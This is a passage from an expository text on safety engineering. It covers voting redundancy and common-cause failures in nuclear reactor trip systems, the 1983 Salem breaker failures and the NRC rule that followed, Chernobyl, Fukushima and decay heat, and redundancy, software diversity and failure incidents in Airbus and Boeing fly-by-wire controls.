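The chance that a channel has already failed grows steadily after each test. It is about Dt at time t after the test and averages DT/2, or 4.4 × 10⁻³, over the year. A single channel would therefore miss about one shutdown in 230.

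Under one-out-of-two voting, either channel can trip the reactor, so a shutdown is missed only if both have failed. The chance that both have failed by time t is (Dt)², which averages (DT)²/3 over the year, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Squaring one channel's yearly average would give (DT)²/4, which is too low because both channels are most likely to have failed shortly before the yearly test.

Under two-out-of-two voting, the failure of either channel blocks the trip, so the chance of a missed shutdown is 2Dt, which averages DT, or 8.8 × 10⁻³. Two-out-of-three voting misses a shutdown if any two channels have failed. There are three such pairs, so the chance is 3(Dt)², which averages (DT)², or 7.7 × 10⁻⁵. Two-out-of-four voting misses a shutdown if any three channels have failed. There are four such combinations, so the chance is 4(Dt)³, which averages (DT)³, or 6.7 × 10⁻⁷.

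If one vote is enough to shut down the reactor, n channels that each give F false signals per hour cause nF false shutdowns per hour. If two votes are needed, a false shutdown occurs only when a second channel gives a false signal during the eight hours (r) staff take to repair the first, so the rate is n(n − 1)F²r.

| Voting rule | Missed shutdowns per demand, independent failures | Missed shutdowns per demand, 5% of failures shared | False shutdowns per year, independent signals |
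|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 0.088 |
| One-out-of-two | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.18 |
| Two-out-of-two | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two-out-of-three | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two-out-of-four | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

With two channels, a designer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Compared with a single channel, one-out-of-two voting cuts missed shutdowns by a factor of about 170 but doubles false ones, while two-out-of-two voting cuts false shutdowns by a factor of about 6,000 but doubles missed ones. With a third channel, two-out-of-three voting reduces both, cutting missed shutdowns by a factor of 57 and false ones by a factor of about 2,000. A fourth channel is useful mainly during maintenance, because the other three can still vote two-out-of-three while technicians test one.

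### Failures with a shared cause

The second column assumes that channels fail independently, but they do not. Suppose that 5% of a channel's dangerous failures have a cause that disables all the channels together, such as a wrong calibration procedure. These shared failures occur at a rate of 0.05D, and the chance that one is present, averaged over the year, is 0.05 × DT/2, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Adding channels cannot reduce this chance, because it does not depend on the number of channels.

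The third column includes these failures. They account for about 90% of the missed shutdowns under one-out-of-two voting, three-quarters under two-out-of-three, and nearly all under two-out-of-four, where a missed shutdown is about 330 times as likely as calculated for independent failures. They make little difference under two-out-of-two voting, because one failed channel is enough to block the trip. The chance of a missed shutdown falls slightly there, because a single shared failure replaces two separate ones.

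Shared causes affect false shutdowns in the same way. If shared causes such as electrical disturbances produce 5% of false signals, a two-out-of-three system will shut down falsely about once in 230 years, compared with once in 24,000 years if the signals are independent.

A designer can reduce the shared failures by testing more often. Testing every three months lowers the chance from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the channels on different dates also helps, because a fault common to all of them will show up at whichever test comes first. The designer can also add a second set of equipment that works differently, though different designs can still share a fault, as the section on aircraft discusses for software.

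With shared failures included, one-out-of-two voting still misses slightly fewer shutdowns than two-out-of-three. If the plant needs a trip once every two years, one-out-of-two voting provides one extra successful shutdown in about 43,000 years. It also causes more than 7,000 extra false shutdowns over that period. Under the earlier rule for false stops, it is safer only if a missed shutdown does more than 7,000 times as much harm as a false one.

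### What the plants recorded

The best figures for real systems come from studies that Idaho National Laboratory did for the NRC. The *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* estimates from 1984 to 1995 data that protection systems in Westinghouse reactors would fail to trip the reactor about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ times per demand. Common-cause failures accounted for about 95% of this. The *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* gives 6.5 to 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for Combustion Engineering reactors, with common causes contributing about 99%.

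Shared failures also dominate at the plants, but the plants' failure probabilities are 10 to 30 times lower than the illustration's 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. More frequent testing explains part of the difference. Eide and colleagues report that Westinghouse plants tested each channel every three months and each of the two sets of logic and breakers every two months, in alternate months. Most faults in such a plant would also set off at least three kinds of trip signal, so a problem with one kind of sensor need not block the trip. Depending on the part, the chance of a disabling common-cause failure was between 0.2% and 8% of the chance that one such part failed, compared with 5% in the illustration.

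Across all reactor makers, normal wear and drift out of specification caused 80% of the common-cause events, design and manufacturing 7%, and human error 6%. Most of these events left the parts degraded but still working. Tests and routine tours of the plant revealed nearly all the component failures in the Combustion Engineering study, and only two appeared when the reactor had to trip.

The analysts calculated these probabilities by estimating how often each part failed and combining the estimates in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would stop the system from working. Counting actual failed shutdowns gives a higher probability of failure. In the NRC's figures, Westinghouse reactors had one complete failure in 4,975 demands up to 1983, or 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. Adding the years to 1995 gives one in 10,182, or about 10⁻⁴, more than four times the fault tree result.

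Both methods have weaknesses. The fault-tree study left out the one complete failure, at Salem in 1983. There was a reason to exclude it, since the owners changed the breakers afterwards, but a fault tree contains only the failures its analysts thought of. NRC staff had argued in 1983 that counting failures of the whole system was the best way to allow for common causes, but one failure is too few for a precise estimate. By ordinary statistics, one failure in 10,182 demands is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, a range that includes the fault-tree result. The NRC sensibly concluded that other defences should stay in place because nobody could know the probability precisely.

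Liu, Ma and Lane, of Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, find the reliability of digital protection systems difficult to quantify because there is little operating experience with them and the usual models poorly represent the links between hardware and software.

The record of unnecessary trips is less clear, because the NRC's count of automatic trips includes both false trips and those the plant needed. Automatic trips fell from an average of six per reactor in 1980 to four in 1983 and about 0.5 a year from 1997. Owners had a commercial reason to reduce them, since the NRC estimated that replacement power after a false trip cost $500,000 a day for two to six days.

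Fewer trips also made the plants safer, because the protection system can fail each time it is needed. For Westinghouse reactors, the NRC multiplied 0.5 demands a year by a 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ chance that the trip fails and a 0.047 chance that the backup measures fail too, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Cutting the demands from four a year to 0.5 lowered the risk as much as making the protection system one-eighth as likely to fail would have. The actual improvement is somewhat smaller, because operators now trip more reactors by hand before the automatic system acts. Counting those trips would roughly double the demands.

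### Salem, 1983

Salem Unit 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey, had two trip breakers, and either could shut it down. On 22 February 1983 the reactor was starting up, at 20% power, when the water in a steam generator ran low. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later the operators, who had seen the level falling, tripped the reactor by hand. According to the NRC's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, investigators concentrated on the manual trip and did not notice that the automatic one had failed. The plant restarted. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again, and 25 seconds passed before the operators tripped the reactor.

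Each breaker had two coils that could open it. The undervoltage coil was always powered and released a latch when it lost power. The shunt coil was normally unpowered and opened the breaker when it received power. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage coil, while the manual switch operated both. At Salem the undervoltage coils lost power as designed, but the latches had jammed and the breakers stayed closed. The safety analysis had not relied on the shunt coils, which a cut wire would have disabled, but they opened the breakers and shut down the reactor when operators used the manual switch.

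The design followed the fail-safe principle, but that principle covers only the loss of power, and the fault here was friction. *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983) lists dust, missing lubricant, corrosion, wear and more frequent operation than the designers had intended as possible causes. Nobody had carried out preventive maintenance on the breakers since their installation. In January 1983, after a similar breaker had failed at Unit 2, technicians cleaned and lubricated the latches on Unit 1, but the job was recorded as unrelated to safety. Both breakers worked on 20 February, two days before they failed together. Dircks, the NRC's executive director for operations, considered wear from frequent use the most probable cause. If he was right, tests and false trips helped to wear out the breakers, so testing a breaker more often can make it less reliable.

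Later data from Eide and colleagues put the chance that an undervoltage coil fails to open its breaker at about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per demand. If Salem's two coils had failed independently, they would have failed together about once in 16 million demands. They failed together twice in four days because they were the same age and design and both lacked maintenance.

The plant computer recorded the first failure, but staff did not recognise it until four days later, on 26 February, after NRC inspectors asked questions and someone reread the printout. Swiss railway engineers designed their circuits to withhold the next permission until there was proof that a relay had fallen, but Salem's owner could restart the reactor without comparable proof that the breakers had responded to the automatic signal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* reports that the NRC fined the owner $850,000,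 its largest fine at the time.

The NRC later estimated that each event had about a 2.3 × 10⁻³ chance of ending in core damage, assuming that operators fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten. It helped that power was low and that operators were already at the right control panel. After a failed trip at a Westinghouse plant, the coolant pressure could pass its limit in about 100 seconds if nobody acted. NRC staff held that a plant should not rely on its operators during the first ten minutes of an accident.

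### The rule that followed

In July 1983 the NRC sent owners a letter, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*. An ATWS, or "anticipated transient without scram", is a foreseeable disturbance after which the reactor fails to trip. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, the actions included finding the cause of every unplanned trip before restarting, maintaining and testing the breakers properly, and connecting the automatic signal to the shunt coil in Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox reactors. Each breaker would then open if either mechanism worked.

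A federal rule followed in June 1984 and is still in force. *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires equipment that is different from the normal trip system and independent of it. In every pressurised-water reactor, this equipment must stop the turbine and start an emergency water supply to the steam generators. Reactors by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second system for releasing the rods. Boiling-water reactors need a second way to drive the rods in and a system that injects boron, which absorbs neutrons.

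At a meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr asked how a second shutdown system would address the problem at Salem, which was poor maintenance and management. A badly run plant could neglect two systems as easily as one. The argument for using different equipment in the second system is that the same neglect is less likely to disable both at once. The NRC did not require the second rod-release system at Westinghouse plants, although Salem was a Westinghouse plant. In those reactors, the coolant slows the reaction enough as it heats up to limit the pressure, except during about 1% of each fuel cycle. In the other two makes, this effect could be too weak for up to half the cycle.

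The NRC judged in 2003 that the rule had worked. It had cost $166 million instead of the expected $354 million, mainly because the new equipment had caused fewer false trips than forecast. In *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the rule "too little, too late", because other measures had already reduced the hazard. The NRC's analysis partly supports this criticism. The NRC found that the new backup equipment had reduced the risk less than the fall in the number of trips had. It had recommended reducing trips alongside the rule but had not required it.

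### Chernobyl: a shutdown that added power

At Salem the rods worked as intended once their power was cut. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, the emergency shutdown first made the reaction stronger. Operators had been running a low-power test with nearly all the control rods withdrawn when they pressed the shutdown button.

The reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons, which keeps the reaction going, while its cooling water absorbed some of them. Most control rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, with a column of water beneath it. As the rods moved down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing part arrived, so the reaction there grew stronger. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go in fully, but within a few seconds the power rose out of control and destroyed the reactor.

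Specialists still disagree about whether the surge had begun before the operators pressed the button. But the rods could add power in this way, as engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had observed in 1983. This effect was dangerous only in particular conditions, above all when most rods were fully withdrawn. On most other days the button would have shut the reactor down normally, so tests under ordinary conditions could not show that it was safe under the dangerous ones.

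### The heat that remains

Even a perfect trip stops only the chain reaction. The fragments of split atoms are radioactive, and their decay goes on heating the fuel. A common approximation, based on work by Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner in the 1940s, is

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + L)^(−0.2)]

P is the heat from decay, P₀ is the reactor's power before the trip, t is the time since the trip, and L is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The table gives the results for a reactor that had run for a year at 3,000 megawatts of heat. More exact methods can give results that differ from these by some tens of per cent.

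| Time since the trip | Share of full power | Heat in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 190 |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 14 |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4 |

The heat drops quickly at first and then very slowly. After a day it can still boil away about six kilograms of water every second, or more than 500 tonnes a day. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel is uncovered, overheats and melts. A tripped reactor is therefore in the kind of safe state the IEC's draft describes, one that exists only while something keeps controlling the equipment.

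The trip system has to work once, in a few seconds. After that, safety depends on a cooling system that has to keep working for weeks. Suppose, again for illustration, that cooling fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it fails during the first day is about one in 400, and over 30 days it is about 7%. Repairs lower the real risk. As the heat declines, the water takes longer to boil away, so reactor operators, unlike an aircraft's crew, gain more time for repairs.

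Most cooling pumps need electricity. A tripped reactor no longer generates any, so the plant takes it from the grid or, if the grid fails, from emergency diesel generators. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) warns that losing the grid can impair a plant's ability to reach safe shutdown and stay there. South Texas Unit 1 lost grid power on 24 July 2024. The reactor tripped, and the diesels and emergency water pumps started. The NRC put the chance that such an event leads to core damage at 4 × 10⁻⁶.

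This figure gives a rough value for the harm done by a shutdown. Compared with the estimate of 2.3 × 10⁻³ for Salem, it implies that one missed trip is as dangerous as about 575 trips in which the grid is lost. The comparison is crude because it mixes two plants and two models made decades apart, and a false trip with the grid still connected should be safer than one without it. But one-out-of-two voting was the safer choice only if a missed trip was more than 7,000 times as dangerous as a false one, so accepting frequent false trips to avoid missed ones may reduce safety as well as cost the owner money.

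Emergency generators, like trip breakers, can fail unnoticed between tests. One at the Waterford plant in Louisiana broke down during a 24-hour test in October 2024, and the NRC counted the plant as exposed to the fault for 94 days. Idaho National Laboratory's *System Study* (Ma, 2025) evaluates the unreliability of emergency power at 93 US reactors.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a great earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi tripped automatically, as designed. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesels started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled the diesels, or the switchgear distributing their power, at units 1 to 4. It also wrecked the pumps that used seawater to carry heat away. By the formula above, decay heat was then about 1.1% of full power, or about 15 megawatts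 in unit 1, the smallest of the three reactors. Over the next few days the fuel melted in all three.

The plant had several generators and could have lost one or two safely, but one flood reached nearly all of them. This was the kind of shared failure that the 5% term in the voting arithmetic represents, on a much larger scale. A designer who only multiplied together the small chances of each generator failing to start would have missed this risk.

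Unit 1 had a cooling device that needed no pumps. Steam from the reactor rose into pipes inside a tank of water, condensed and ran back by gravity. Its valves were designed to close if a pipe broke, to stop radioactive steam from escaping, and also if the circuit that detected breaks lost power. The Japanese government's investigation committee concluded that this fail-safe function closed the valves when the flood cut the control power. Operators had shut one of them a few minutes earlier to slow the cooling. Closing the valves was the safe response to a broken pipe, but here it helped to cut off the reactor's cooling.

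One air-cooled generator at unit 6 survived with its switchgear. Units 5 and 6 were already shut down for inspection when the earthquake struck, but the fuel in their cores still needed cooling. Operators used the generator to power both units and kept the fuel in both intact.

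## Fly-by-wire aircraft: safety without a safe state

A fire in a tunnel can make it dangerous for a train to stop, but for an aircraft, stopping is always dangerous between take-off and landing. Airliners still rely on flight-control computers that sometimes fail, and on other computers to take over when they do.

Airbus' *Safety innovation 1* (2022) uses the term *fly-by-wire* for flight controls in which computers process inputs from the pilot or autopilot and send electrical signals to actuators. The actuators move the control surfaces, which are the movable parts of the wings and tail. The elevators raise and lower the nose, the ailerons and spoilers roll the aircraft, and the rudder swings the nose left or right. In older airliners, cables and rods connected the pilot's controls to the surfaces or their hydraulic valves. Replacing these with electrical signals saves weight, and the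 computers can hold the aircraft within safe limits, for example by preventing a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift.

### Why the controls have to keep working

A control system could stop by cutting the power to its actuators or by freezing the control surfaces where they are. If it cuts the power, the surfaces drift with the airflow and the pilot can no longer steer. If it freezes them during a turn, the aircraft keeps turning. An aircraft in level flight may stay roughly level for some time, but gusts will disturb it, and the pilot cannot line it up with a runway or raise its nose to land.

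United Airlines Flight 232 came close to this condition in 1989. The tail engine of the DC-10 burst, and the debris drained all three hydraulic systems, so no control surface responded. The crew steered for about 45 minutes by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

A single control surface may still have a safe state. Rushby describes a surface that locks in its neutral position when its control signals have no clear majority. Bartley's *Boeing B-777* (2001) describes a similar arrangement for that aircraft's elevators, each of which is moved by two actuators. If one actuator fails, it resists so little that the other can still move the elevator. If both fail, they lock the elevator hydraulically to prevent flutter, a vibration that could tear it off. The pilot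 can then fly with the elevator on the other side, so the lock is safe only while other surfaces still move.

On the Airbus A310, in the early 1980s, computers used electrical signals to control only the slats, flaps and spoilers. According to Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a surface that moved by itself could be catastrophic, but losing the function only gave the crew more work. Computers that switched themselves off when they detected a fault were therefore good enough. On the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers controlled every surface, so the system had to be "available under all circumstances" (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001). It must never send a wrong signal or stop sending signals altogether.

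### One in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA asks manufacturers to show that such conditions are "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. The European standard, CS-25, limits the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition to about 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion, according to the training company Sassofia (2024).

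The number comes from dividing up an acceptable accident rate. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts with a limit of one accident in ten million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each can have at most a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The target therefore applies to one failure condition at a time. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in total. A condition that occurs at the permitted rate has about a 6% chance of happening in that fleet. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about six accidents on average.

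The FAA requires the manufacturer to assume that any single part or connection will fail during a flight, however low the calculated probability, and the failure must not be catastrophic. Several failures count as a single one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. For flight controls, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used to exempt single failures that the manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable, but *CS-25 Amendment 24* removed that exemption.

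The FAA calls this approach "fail-safe design", which can be confusing because its techniques include backup systems that keep a function working after a failure. A car engineer would call the result fail-operational.

### Airbus: computers that switch themselves off

Each Airbus flight-control computer is really two computers in one box, and it handles a fault as follows:

1. The command channel calculates the movement of a control surface and drives the actuator.
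2. The monitoring channel checks the command channel. It has its own processor, memory and power supply, and different software.
3. If their results differ by too much, the channel that detects the difference opens relays that cut the computer off from the rest of the aircraft. The monitoring channel also switches off a valve, which puts the actuator into standby.
4. Another computer, already powered and running, takes over almost at once, with little or no jerk of the surface.

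Each computer is fail-safe because it goes silent when it finds a fault, and the flight controls as a whole are fail-operational because a spare takes over. Traverse and colleagues give the example of the A340-600, where any one of four computers can control pitch on its own.

A rough calculation shows how many spares are needed. Suppose each computer switches itself off once in 10,000 hours, failures are independent, and every flight lasts ten hours and starts with all the computers working. Each computer then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching off during a flight. With two computers, both will switch off once in a million flights, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 times too often. With three, the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and with four it is 10⁻¹³. Traverse and colleagues likewise say that three computers would meet the safety objectives for the A340-600. The fourth allows the aircraft to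 depart with one out of order.

The chance h that stopping a computer does harm is close to zero for the first of four, because spares remain. The designer can therefore make the monitoring sensitive and accept some false stops. But h rises as the spares run out, and it is 1 if only one computer is left and nothing else can move the surfaces.

If every fault produced a wrong command and every uncaught wrong command were catastrophic, the monitoring could miss only one fault in 100,000 before catastrophic failures exceeded 10⁻⁹ per hour. Likewise, only one failure in 100,000 may have a shared cause that stops all the computers. In the American reactor data, 0.2% to 8% of failures in identical parts had a shared cause, at least 200 times that limit.

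Airbus therefore uses two types of computer. On the A380, for example, the primary and secondary computers have different processors, and different tools generate their programs. The secondary computers also leave out some of the flight protections and passenger-comfort functions, so less can go wrong in them.

Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which these differences helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the rising temperature disabled both computers of one type, because some computers of that type contained a component that could not withstand the specified heat. On an A340, one faulty component temporarily disabled the logic of all three primary computers, until a reset restored them. Such differences are becoming harder to maintain because there are fewer suppliers of electronic components. Two teams that choose independently may well buy the same part, so Airbus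 now has the teams agree on different ones.

When too many sensors fail, the flight controls switch to simpler *control laws*, the rules that determine how the control surfaces respond to the pilot's input. In normal law, the computers use three air-data and inertial units, which measure speed, attitude and other quantities. The computers prevent the pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. With only one unit left, warnings replace these protections. With none, the aircraft goes to direct law, in which the surfaces follow the stick much as they do on a conventional aircraft. On the A320, pilots who lose all the computers can still use a mechanical connection to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

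This degraded operation gives the pilots more to do when they are already dealing with a failure. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a control law without stall protection. The pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recover it. All 228 people on board died, although the probes had started working again within about a minute. The flight controls had degraded as designed, but the design relied on pilots who had little practice at flying the aircraft by hand at cruising altitude.

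### The Boeing 777: three computers of three lanes

Boeing's 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three *lanes* that perform the same calculations. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy for all hardware resources: computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. The redundancy works only if a faulty part cannot spread its fault to the others, so Yeh, like the Airbus engineers, starts with parts that become passive when they fail.

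Bartley describes two levels of comparison. Within a computer, two lanes shut down the third if its output is wrong. FlightGlobal adds that the computer keeps working with two lanes but shuts down if it loses another. The three computers also exchange their commands for each actuator, and each passes on the middle value. If they calculate elevator angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 15 degrees, all three send 2.1, so the 15-degree value has no effect even before the faulty computer is identified.

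The same method protects the inputs. If one of three radio altimeters gives a height of 500 feet when the aircraft is at 200, the computers use the middle reading. Carrying on after a fault in this way requires three sources. If only two are left and they disagree, the computers can detect the fault but cannot tell which reading is right, so they discard both.

An airline may keep a 777 in service for up to ten days with two of the nine lanes failed, if they are in different computers, and for one day with a whole computer failed. Boeing therefore installed more redundancy than the aircraft needs to survive a flight, and airlines use the excess to postpone repairs.

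If all three primary computers fail, the aircraft enters direct mode. Four simpler, mainly analogue electronic units then read the pilot's controls and drive the actuators themselves. Pilots can also select this mode with a switch. Two spoilers and a backup control for the stabiliser still use mechanical connections.

Boeing varied its software less than Airbus did. According to a page at the University of Bielefeld, the original plan was to write the program in three languages, but Boeing settled on one Ada program compiled for three types of processor. Using different processors protects against a flaw in a chip or a compiler, but a mistake in the shared program would affect all nine lanes at once, so the simpler electronics of direct mode have to protect against that.

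### Why tests cannot prove the target

Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that a billion hours is more than 114,000 years. Even a failure-free test of that length would not be very convincing. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out rates above 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05 when λ is 10⁻⁹, so T must be about three billion hours. A thousand copies of the system running day and night would take about 340 years to reach that total.

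Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software-reliability researchers in London, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a failure-free test should lead someone to believe. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another 10,000 hours is one half, and the chance of lasting another billion is only about one in 100,000. A more optimistic starting belief would give better odds, but the evidence for that belief would have to come from outside the test.

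Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that redundancy does not solve this problem for software. A manufacturer can test one computer for 10,000 hours or so and multiply the probabilities, as in the Airbus calculation above, only if the computers fail independently. Any shared cause of failure has to be so rare that ruling it out would take as long a test as demonstrating the original target.

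Downer broadens this objection, arguing that a test is useful only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and that nobody has a complete list of those ways. Engineers test jet engines by firing freshly killed birds into them, and they still argue about the right kind, number and speed of the birds. Such disagreements matter little for judging whether an engine usually survives, but a great deal for a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

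### Twenty-seven programs

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification and a majority vote decides the output. They argued that if the teams worked independently, their programs would seldom fail on the same input. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this assumption in 1986.

Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities independently write 27 programs to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed on the same case.

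| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Independent failures would have produced only about 125 such tests. The programmers had trouble with the same parts of the problem, even though they had not copied one another. For example, several compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which loses precision when three points lie almost in a line.

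Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this could happen. For each input, let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on it. If two teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ², so

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Suppose a program fails on one input in 1,000 on average. If all inputs are equally difficult, two programs fail together once in a million inputs. But if 1% of the inputs are hard, and a program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest, they fail together once in 10,000 inputs, 100 times as often. This can happen even if the teams work independently, because the difficulty comes from the problem.

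Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues objected that the experiment had not followed his method properly. They argued that a stricter development process, with more testing, would have removed many of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had set out to test only the assumption of statistical independence and had never claimed that using several versions was useless. A NASA-sponsored experiment with 20 programs, published in 1991, also found more coincident failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

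Student programs cannot show how often professionally written versions of flight software fail together, as the critics said. But the critics needed to show that those versions fail independently, and better testing does not ensure that, because the faults that survive it are likely to be the ones everyone finds hard to catch.

The experiment also gives some support to voting. The average program failed about 700 times in the million tests. The counts in the table imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed on the same test about 37 times, so voting would have reduced failures by a factor of about 19. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been more than 600. Different programs are therefore worth having, but multiplying their failure rates would underestimate how often they fail together.

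Traverse and colleagues base their safety claim on a strict development process rather than on such a multiplication. The process includes a formal specification language, automatic code generation, simulation and flight tests, and they treat different software as an additional protection. This answers Knight and Leveson's objection but not Butler and Finelli's, because the process does not yield a failure rate for the software.

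### The argument from experience

Downer agrees that tests and models cannot establish a rate of 10⁻⁹, but finds that airliners have generally been as reliable as the regulators predicted. He explains that regulators do not really rely on the tests. They look at how earlier aircraft performed, judge that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old. The method works because manufacturers change their designs slowly and because investigators study every serious accident for lessons that will still apply to the next model.

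Fly-by-wire fits this account fairly well. Military aircraft had used it for decades before airliners did. Concorde had electrical flight controls with a mechanical backup, and its autopilot used paired command and monitoring channels. *The Past Shapes the Future* (Traverse, 2026) calls the A320 a careful disruption, with a proven architecture and early trials by pilots on a Concorde in 1978 and an A300 in 1983 and 1985.

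Downer uses Concorde as a whole to make the opposite point. Its speed required new wings, alloys and landing gear, so experience with other airliners was of limited use. Concorde made only about 50,000 flights, and one ended in a fatal crash, a much worse rate than conventional airliners have.

The service record is strong evidence, but it does not by itself demonstrate a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Traverse and colleagues reported more than 40 million flight hours on the A320 and its relatives by 2006. Even if the flight controls had caused no catastrophe in that time, the statistics above would only rule out rates higher than about 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 75 times the target. Combining the records of similar types adds hours, but those hours count as evidence only if the differences between the types do not matter. A new type has the least service evidence when it first carries passengers.

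Small changes can also be misleading. Boeing developed the 737 MAX from one of the world's most widely used airliners and added a function that could push the nose down on the signal of a single sensor. The function contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Decades of flying earlier 737s had provided no experience with it. The slow-change argument therefore depends on somebody recognising which changes are important, and that judgement can fail, just as a test can.

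### When redundancy was not enough

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, many of them when they hit the ceiling. According to the Australian investigators, one of the three air-data units had begun sending short spikes of wrong values, including false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. These readings indicated an approaching stall, so the flight computers lowered the nose to prevent it.

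The computers could compare the faulty unit with two good ones, and they rejected most of the spikes. When a reading jumped, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted new data. But if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted it as valid. The investigators knew of no other such event in 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, and no test was likely to include two spikes with exactly that spacing. Airbus changed the method afterwards. The air-data unit would have done no harm if it had stopped sending data, but it kept sending numbers, most of which looked right.

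When a China Airlines A330 touched down at Taipei on 14 June 2020, all three of its primary flight computers shut themselves down almost together, when they should not have. The ground spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers, which normally slow the aircraft, did not work. The pilots braked manually and stopped about nine metres before the end of a wet runway, and nobody was hurt.

Taiwan's investigators found that the command and monitoring channels in each computer had been slightly out of step. The pilots were using the rudder pedals just as the controls switched to the control law used on the ground, so the two channels calculated different rudder positions. The difference exceeded the limit in the first computer, which shut down. The second took over under the same conditions and shut down too, followed by the third.

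These were false stops. If false stops were independent, three within a few seconds would be almost impossible, even at a rate of one in 10,000 hours. Here the shared cause was the monitoring, which was sensitive enough to shut down three working computers, and each handover passed the problem to a computer that would react in the same way. The secondary computers, which were of a different type, still controlled the surfaces, but the crew had only seconds to respond to the shutdowns.

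On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the crew. It diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons if that computer ran a recent version of its software. Rushby calls faults of this type transient because the device works normally again once the particle or electrical disturbance has passed, although it may still hold corrupted data. Transient faults are many times more common than permanent ones, and engineers inspecting the hardware afterwards may find nothing wrong.

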